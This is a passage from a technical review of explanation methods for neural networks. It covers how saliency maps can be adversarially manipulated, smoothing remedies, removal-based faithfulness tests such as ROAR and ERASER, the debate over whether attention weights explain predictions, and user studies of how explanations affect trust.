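They tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 ImageNet pictures that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly. Even after random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

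That figure makes the effect of the noise look larger than it was. Two unrelated rankings of the roughly 50,000 pixels in such an image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, so the maps still had a good deal in common. According to the paper's appendix, random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small areas within them were sensitive to it.

The optimized changes were far more effective at the same size. For example, one moved the highlights in a picture from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. The network's confidence did not change significantly in these experiments. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, possibly because it averages slopes at 100 points, but its maps also changed a great deal.

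Explanations that don't use heatmaps can be fragile too. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on a test picture would change if a given training example had counted for more or less in training. Ghorbani and colleagues applied them to a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. After an optimized change of size 8 to the test picture, only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five on average. In one case, the most influential pictures for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. Random noise of about the same size had much less effect, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8 between the influences before and after.

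Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They changed the picture step by step to reduce

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation, t the target map, g the network's output, x the original picture and x′ the altered one. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, the map for an altered picture displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

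The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, including Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Each method was tested on 100 images, with the explanation map of another image as the target. VGG-16's classification never changed, and its output vector typically changed by only about 0.001. Results were similar for three other networks.

Guided Backpropagation fails here even though its map barely changed when Nie's team altered a panda image to change its label. The team was not trying to change the map, and an attack designed to do so can exploit the method's dependence on the network's activations.

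*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) found that someone who controls the model can also alter the network so that its saliency maps are misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about those two widely used explanation methods.

### Curvature and smoothing

A gradient map changes when the slopes of the network's output change. For a small alteration δ, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient as

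∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H · δ

where ∇S is the gradient of the class score and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. Its entries measure how quickly the slope for one pixel changes as another pixel changes. In a linear model they are all zero, so no alteration can affect the gradient. A deep network has many bends, and a picture close to one needs only a small push to reach a region with different slopes.

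The number of pixels matters as well. In the simplest nonlinear model, S = q(w · x), where q is a smooth curve, every entry of the gradient changes by the same relative amount:

(w · δ) × q″(w · x) / q′(w · x)

The size of this change depends on w · δ. If w has length one and d entries of equal size, each entry has size 1/√d. When every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the products add up to ε√d. With random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about ε in size. A standard ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so the best alteration is about 390 times as effective as random noise. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. This fits the team's finding that explanations of CIFAR-10 images are less fragile, although the team also used a different network for those images.

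This model does not explain why the highlights move. Every entry changes by the same proportion, so a rescaled heatmap would look the same. The alteration also follows the output's steepest direction, so it changes the prediction as much as possible. A network with several hidden neurons avoids both problems. Its gradient is a weighted mixture of the neurons' weights, and a small alteration can change the mixture while hardly changing the output. The paper's appendix shows, for two layers, that the direction that most changes the gradient generally differs from the one that most changes the output.

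Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All pictures with exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, but the perpendicular turns wherever the surface curves. On a circle of radius r, for example, the curvature is 1/r, and walking a distance s turns the perpendicular by an angle of s/r. For a high-dimensional surface, the team proved that

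‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

where h is the gradient scaled to length one, λ is the largest curvature near the picture p, and d is the distance from p to p₀ along the surface. This distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two pictures, so pictures that look alike can have very different explanations. C depends on the weights. β comes from softplus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU:

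softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes softplus almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β rounds off its corner.

The bound suggests computing the explanation with softplus and a small β while the original network still makes the predictions. With β around 1, the manipulated maps returned to roughly their original form. Maps computed this way were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. For a network with one layer, this smoothing is provably equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and infinitely many samples. In deeper networks, the two methods produced similar maps, but softplus needed only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. The proof of the bound covers only the gradient, so the evidence that smoothing protects LRP and the other methods is experimental.

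The function S = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which returns the larger of its two inputs, illustrates both the problem and the drawback of the remedy.

| Input | S | Gradient of S | Gradient with softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (0.5025, 0.4975) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

The inputs are almost the same and the output is identical, but the gradient switches completely from one feature to the other. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros switches too, because the path to each input stays on one side of the bend. Softplus makes the explanation stable by changing the function being explained, and the new function's output at both inputs is about 1.70. At (1.01, 1.00), a tiny increase in x₂ has no effect on S, yet the smoothed gradient gives x₂ almost half the credit. The smoothed gradient may still be more useful to someone interested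 in larger changes, since raising x₂ by 0.1 does raise S.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report that replacing ReLUs with softplus in an Inception network improved its infidelity score, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes. They appear to have compared the smoothed network's explanations with that network's own outputs. If so, the improvement shows that a smoother network is easier to explain, but not that its maps are more faithful to the original network.

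### Fragile maps and unfaithful maps

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from their results that the explanation methods are broken. The gradient describes the network at one particular input, so if the network responds differently at the altered input, a correct map has to change. The example of the larger input supports this. At (1.01, 1.00), a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small increase in x₂ does not. At (1.00, 1.01), the reverse is true. Both gradients are faithful, but anyone who expected similar inputs to have similar explanations would distrust them.

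This argument is strongest for the gradient, because a correct score is exactly defined. It is much weaker for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps do not measure how the output responds to a change in the input. When an attacker makes one of these maps resemble another photograph's map, we cannot tell from the manipulated map alone whether the network has begun to process the picture differently or the method has exaggerated a trivial difference.

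*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) extends the argument to both kinds of experiment, attributing the failures under slight alterations and under the constant shift to unstable models. It concludes that better explanation methods are not enough and that the models themselves must improve. This reading is reasonable for the slight alterations, but it doesn't fit the constant shift. The shifted network gives every picture the same output and gradient as the original, so it is exactly as stable. Improving the model would not help, because even a perfectly linear model fails in the same way, as the two-pixel example shows.

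The cause must therefore lie in the explanation. For Integrated Gradients, the cause is an unstated change of baseline from black to white, and the maps agree again once the baseline moves with the data. The scores were correct for the baseline used, but a user who saw only the heatmap could not know that the baseline had changed. Gradient times input and LRP do not let the user correct for the shift directly. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data first, for example by subtracting the average picture, which cancels any constant shift. Zero then stands for the average picture in both encodings, though they caution that normalization won't protect against every other transformation.

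A stable map is not necessarily faithful either. An edge detector doesn't use the model at all, but its output changes little when the picture changes imperceptibly, so choosing a method for its stability alone could favour one that ignores the model.

Fragility is a practical problem even when the map is faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The map may correctly describe the network's response to one image even if noise too faint to see would have moved the highlight. But the doctor needs a location that would stay the same in another image of the same tissue.

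## Experiments that remove or replace what an explanation marks as important

If a saliency map correctly marks the pixels or words that a classifier relied on, removing them should change the output more than removing others. Removal tests measure this, so they address whether the map's scores are right, which a randomization test cannot determine.

Sundararajan and colleagues had distrusted such tests because damaged pictures are unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of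 the information needed to classify the pictures, and about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points came from the original network's unfamiliarity with the damage.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their test around this finding and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture, and rank the pixels of each picture by their scores.
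2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. The team did this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The team trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results.
4. Compare this accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random. A good ranking should produce a lower one.

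The experiments used images from ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). Random removal and an edge detector served as controls because neither uses the network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after 90% of the pixels were removed.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
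| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal and the edge detector. The paper says they did worse than random at every removal level, but its own figures show Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

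Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve the gradient's ranking of pixels either. On Food 101, accuracy was still 83.14% after the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, almost as high as for intact pictures. SmoothGrad averages the scores from several noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares instead, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel's slopes in four noisy copies are 3, −3, 3 and −3, and another's are all 1. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared 9 and 1, and VarGrad 9 and 0. The last two methods rank the first pixel higher because its positive and negative slopes no longer cancel.

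The signs of the scores probably also explain why the three basic methods did worse than chance. Hooker's team ranked pixels by signed score, so the pixels that counted most strongly against the class ranked last and remained after the top 90% were removed. Large scores of either sign tend to fall on the object, so the remaining pixels probably still showed parts of it. A reverse experiment in the same paper, which kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest, supports this reading. With Integrated Gradients on Birdsnap, a retrained network reached 62.64% accuracy from only the top tenth of the pixels and 60.30% from only the bottom tenth, compared with about 38% from a random tenth.

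When the team squared the scores of the basic methods before ranking, which removes the signs, all three did slightly better than random. Removing the signs made Integrated Gradients look better here, though it had made the method look worse in the weight randomization test. Squaring alone still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so signs explain why the basic methods failed to match random removal, but not the much larger gap between them and those two methods.

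### The retrained network is a different network

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but it measures the accuracy of a new network, which may have learned to use different features from the original network that the map describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may have been available elsewhere in the picture.

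As an example of the second possibility, a signal of 1 and a noise of 5 produce three measurements: signal plus noise (6), noise minus signal (4), and noise alone (5). A model recovers the signal by subtracting the third measurement from the first, 6 − 5 = 1. If someone replaces the third measurement with its average, say 0, the model's output changes to 6, so the model relied on that measurement. But a retrained model can take half the difference between the other two, (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and be just as accurate as the original. Under ROAR, the third measurement would then count as unimportant.

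Something similar happens in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each data point has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where z is the signal that determines the label, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise in each. The vectors a and d are fixed, and a is non-zero for only four features, so only those contain the signal. The team tested the worst possible ranking, which puts these four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began to remove the other twelve. With retraining, it stayed up until those twelve were gone, and the team took this as a success for ROAR.

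But the shared noise is typically about ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares model fitted to all 16 features will generally use the other twelve to cancel it. The original model therefore relied on features that the experiment treats as unimportant, and part of the fall without retraining was a real effect of removing them. ROAR measures which inputs contain information about the label that a new model cannot find elsewhere, while faithfulness concerns which inputs the original model used.

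The replaced pixels can also reveal the label. Suppose a map marks exactly the white strokes of a handwritten 3, and the test paints them all the same grey. The image still shows a grey 3 on a black background, which a retrained network could easily read, so a perfect map would get one of the worst possible scores.

### Attention weights in text classifiers

Many text classifiers have a built-in candidate explanation for their predictions, the attention weights. One part of the network turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. An attention layer then gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted average of the lists to the final layer.

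Researchers often printed attention weights as a heatmap over the text and read them as the importance of each word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on tasks including text classification and question answering. They required attention weights to agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient and the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and they required very different weights to lead to a different prediction.

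The attention weights generally met neither requirement. They mostly correlated weakly with the other measures, and Jain and Wallace could often find completely different weights that gave the same output. In one example, a model gave a text a score of 0.01, meaning negative, with most of its attention on the word "waste". Moving the attention to other words, mainly "was", barely changed the output.

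Such alternatives are easy to find because many different sets of weights give the same weighted average. If three words would contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the score, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 1. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, all of which feed into a single output number.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, not how those inputs relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so that removing a weight of 0.6 from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.75, 0.25). Without the rescaling, the weighted average passed to the final layer would shrink towards zero, unlike the averages that layer was trained on.

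The classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. In one group, which applied attention to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of cases. Redundancy partly explains this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

The team then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model's decision changed. They did the same with items ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. If another ranking changes the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking did not put the most important items first. In all 16 models whose inputs to attention reflected the surrounding words, the number of texts in which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the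 number in which the attention ranking did.

The test favors the gradient because it changes the attention weights, and the gradient measures how the decision responds to such changes. But the comparison still shows that smaller sets of weights could change the decision and that ranking by attention did not identify them. Attention did about as well as the gradient, or better, in models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith suggest that a network that processes the whole text together spreads a word's information over many positions, so a weight on one position no longer corresponds to one word.

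### The reply to Jain and Wallace

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures of importance, but they object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone. But a trained network computes its weights from the text, and there may be no single network that could produce all of these alternatives. Replacing pixels with grey raises a similar objection, because both interventions put the network in a state that may never occur in normal use.

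Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the models with the same weight on every word. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. On one, the score went from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that attention is not an explanation when a model doesn't need it, so changing attention on such tasks cannot show whether useful attention explains anything.

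For the other datasets, they trained a second network with the explicit goal of copying the original network's outputs while attending to different words. It minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the outputs and α for the attention weights of the new network a and the original network b. TVD and KL measure how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how much the new network gains by moving its attention away from the original.

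On IMDb film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its attention had a divergence of 0.405 from the original attention, on a scale where 0 means identical and about 0.69 means no overlap. In general, however, attention could change less without affecting the output than the separate searches had suggested. The exception was SST, a set of short film reviews, on which attention could change almost without limit with little effect on the output.

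They then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the original ones by training a simpler model that processes each word separately and giving it a fixed set of attention weights for each text. The table gives the F1 scores on two hospital datasets, diabetes and anemia, and two sets of film reviews.

| Weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
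| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned by itself. On three of the four datasets, the alternative weights were much less useful. Trained attention therefore picks out words that are informative about the label. But because a different model gained this benefit, the experiment, like ROAR, doesn't establish that the original network based its decisions on those words.

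Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply raised the standard for evidence against attention by requiring alternative weights that a model could learn. They also pointed out that a second explanation does not make the first false or useless, particularly if the aim is only a plausible account. They did not refute the weak correlations, and they confirmed that some networks can give nearly the same answers with quite different attention. They concluded that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

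Later work also questioned the correlations. *Order in the Court* argues that a low correlation between two importance rankings reveals little about either ranking. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes another study, in which attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement in tasks that compare two texts, but did not explain the model's behaviour in tasks with only one.

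### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned removal tests for text into a standard benchmark. It has seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. An explanation here is a set of words r taken from a text x. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, the two measures of faithfulness are

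comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should keep the probability high.

Suppose a model gives the review "Another dull film by Smith" a 0.95 probability of being negative. A person marks "dull" as the reason, but the model relies mostly on "Smith", because Smith's films got bad reviews in its training data.

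| Marked word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency | Agrees with the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Smith | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | No |

The faithful explanation, "Smith", scores better on both measures, while "dull" scores better on agreement with the person. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human-marked passages as a measure of plausibility and report it separately.

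An explanation can also score well on one faithfulness measure and poorly on the other. If a review contains both "dull" and "awful" and either word alone is enough for the model to make the same prediction, an explanation that marks only "awful" will have good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness.

For methods that score every word, the benchmark removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words and averages the results. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human marks, but removing the words it ranked highest had less effect than removing those chosen by the gradient or LIME:

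| Ranking | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

One method can score best on both plausibility and faithfulness. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did best on all three measures. Its strong faithfulness results are less surprising given how it works. It runs the model on many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs, so it estimates much the same effects that the benchmark measures.

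The largest gap between agreement and faithfulness in the benchmark may not be real. On reports of clinical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with human marks, while randomly assigned scores got 0.014, yet attention's comprehensiveness was no better than random. The agreement score is the area under a curve of precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) against recall (the share of marked words that were selected). If a method gives every word the same score, this curve has only two end points. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of about (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507, so nearly uniform attention could have produced the high score without finding the passages people marked.

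DeYoung and colleagues do not retrain the model after removing words, so its output may change partly because the remaining text is unusual. They describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### Whether removal tests agree with each other

If removal tests all measured faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this for tests that don't retrain the model. They left out ROAR because it takes a lot of computation and cannot score an individual map. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector.

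One of their tests removed up to 100 pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. Another started with the lowest-ranked pixels, so a smaller fall was better. They replaced the removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

The choice of filling changed which method ranked first. Gradient times input came first with the average colour, and SHAP with random colours. Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first nearly reversed the order, with the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition at the top and gradient times input last. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this to the fact that painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so methods that mark edges do badly when their top-ranked pixels are replaced first. These methods do better in the reverse order because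 they give low scores to large areas of flat colour, which can be replaced without much loss.

The results for individual pictures varied even more. The team measured how consistently a test ranked the methods from one picture to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means a random order. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map of a particular picture is faithful.

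Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores from removing the highest-ranked pixels first with those from removing the lowest-ranked first. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so the correlation should be negative if both measure faithfulness. It was positive for every method, between 0.11 and 0.77, probably because the predictions for some images change easily whichever pixels are removed first. Both scores would then partly measure how fragile the prediction is. The experiment covers one network and one dataset, and they present it only as proof that such tests can be unreliable.

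Even with retraining, removing the pixels an explanation ranks highest and keeping only those pixels can rank explanation methods differently. On Food 101, Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad applied to the gradient was far better than Integrated Gradients at choosing pixels to remove. When they kept only the top tenth of pixels, the order reversed, with accuracy of 82.35% for Integrated Gradients and 74.24% for VarGrad. The similarity of neighbouring pixels could explain both results. Removing scattered pixels destroys less information than removing a solid patch, because a network can fill in the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Keeping scattered pixels also preserves more information, because they sample the whole picture.

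ROAR should therefore favour smooth, compact maps, and experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM's coarse maps did much better than those of Integrated Gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps was enough to close the gap.

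A program that ignores the network could exploit the same preference by ranking the pixels closest to the centre as most important. Removing the top 90% from a standard ImageNet picture would leave only pixels near the corners, from which a retrained network could presumably recognize very little, so the program would easily beat random removal. For methods that mark whole objects, random patches would be a fairer control than random single pixels.

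A revised version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), from 2025 or later, reports that both ROAR and ROAD, a newer removal test that avoids retraining, have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of maps. Agreement between the two tests could therefore reflect a shared bias rather than faithfulness. Other removal tests still disagree with ROAR. For example, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient in the blurring test that Binder and colleagues ran on ImageNet, but worse in ROAR. The revised paper describes the choice among such measures as still contentious.

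## Studies of explanations in use

Researchers can use a removal test to rank saliency maps without anyone looking at them. To learn whether the differences matter to users, researchers have to give people a task and compare the decisions they make when given different explanations, or none.

### A misleading explanation of a bail model

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether a convincing explanation can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The participants were law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions.

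Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 students to mark which of the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two favoured features. It was right in 83% of test cases.

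They also built three explanations of this model, each another set of if-then rules fitted to reproduce the model's predictions. In the second phase, 41 of the students were randomly assigned to see either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail record and failures to appear | Agrees with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
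|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is presumably one person in eleven. Even so, gaps this wide are unlikely to be chance. The students' written reasons also suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

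The agreement column shows what Lakkaraju and Bastani call fidelity, which is weaker than faithfulness because it compares only outputs. They prove that even perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, using an example with two features that always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when the second feature is positive, and the explanation predicts "yes" when the first one is. The explanation matches every prediction but names a feature that the model does not use. If the second feature were race and the first a postcode where only one racial group lived, the explanation would hide the discrimination.

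Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for misleading rules, so their experiment shows what a dishonest seller could do but doesn't measure how often ordinary methods mislead by accident. To test a defence, they let the six remaining students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

### Recognizing wrong predictions

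Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied four existing methods in *HIVE*, without trying to deceive anyone. They ran 19 online studies with 50 crowdworkers each, on photographs of birds and on ImageNet. The methods were Grad-CAM and three image classifiers, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the picture and displays it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture with typical patches from the training pictures.

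In the simpler of two main tasks, participants saw a picture with the explanation of one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right.

| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
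| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants found the explanations convincing for about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, no group did the task without explanations, and such a group would have had no basis for answering because the researchers had hidden the class names. Part of the 60% may therefore reflect a general tendency to say yes. The difference between the two columns is more informative, and for Grad-CAM on birds it is only about five percentage points.

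The second task guards against this willingness to agree. Participants saw one picture with four explanations, each for a different class, and had to choose the correct class, so they could not simply accept what they saw. Hiding the class names kept them from relying on their own knowledge, and few people can tell similar bird species apart anyway. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

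When the bird classifier was right, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, the only two methods tested on wrong predictions. Grad-CAM helped participants find the right answer when the classifier was right, but they did no better than guessing with it when the classifier was wrong.

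This result is not evidence that Grad-CAM is unfaithful. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the region that caused the error, but someone who cannot tell two sparrows apart has no way of knowing that the region was misleading. In a variant of the task that comes closer to measuring faithfulness, participants had to identify the class the classifier had chosen, whether or not it was correct. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when the classifier was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%.

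BagNet scored low even though its heatmaps are part of its computation. It predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps of the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. An explanation can thus be faithful by construction and still not show people what the model predicted.

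They also compared participants' answers with three automatic scores of how well a Grad-CAM map matches the object's location, and found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence. Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they required a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it in low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones, such as driving.

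### Finding a faulty model

An engineer may want to use explanations to judge a whole model instead of a single prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

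One model was sound. The others had been trained on partly wrong labels, had a randomized top layer, were tested on breeds outside their training data, or relied on the background. The sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods, and the model trained on partly wrong labels received 1, 2 and 1. Participants also rejected the models with a random layer or unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason for rejecting all three models was the wrong predictions, and they seldom cited the maps.

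The model that relied on the background received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues stress this indecision. For two of the methods, the ratings were still two points below the sound model's, which suggests that the maps had some effect. Everyone saw maps, so the study did not test how people would have done with the predictions alone. The team also cautions that people may rely less on predictions when they know nothing about the subject.

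The maps were not the problem here. In a separate computational experiment, the team trained a classifier on images that showed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo. The classifier told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in images without animals, and all 15 attribution methods the team tested marked the background as important.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a comparison group that saw only predictions. They also told some participants, but not others, about possible spurious cues, which are features that go with a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before.

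Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third kind of explanation, TCAV, measures how much a model's predictions depend on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Model using the cue, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Model using the cue, informed |
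|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among uninformed participants, each of the three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. These participants became less sure of the model but did not reject it. The influential training pictures did not help people tell the models apart, since the sound model also received a 3. Only informed participants who were shown TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has thought of in advance.

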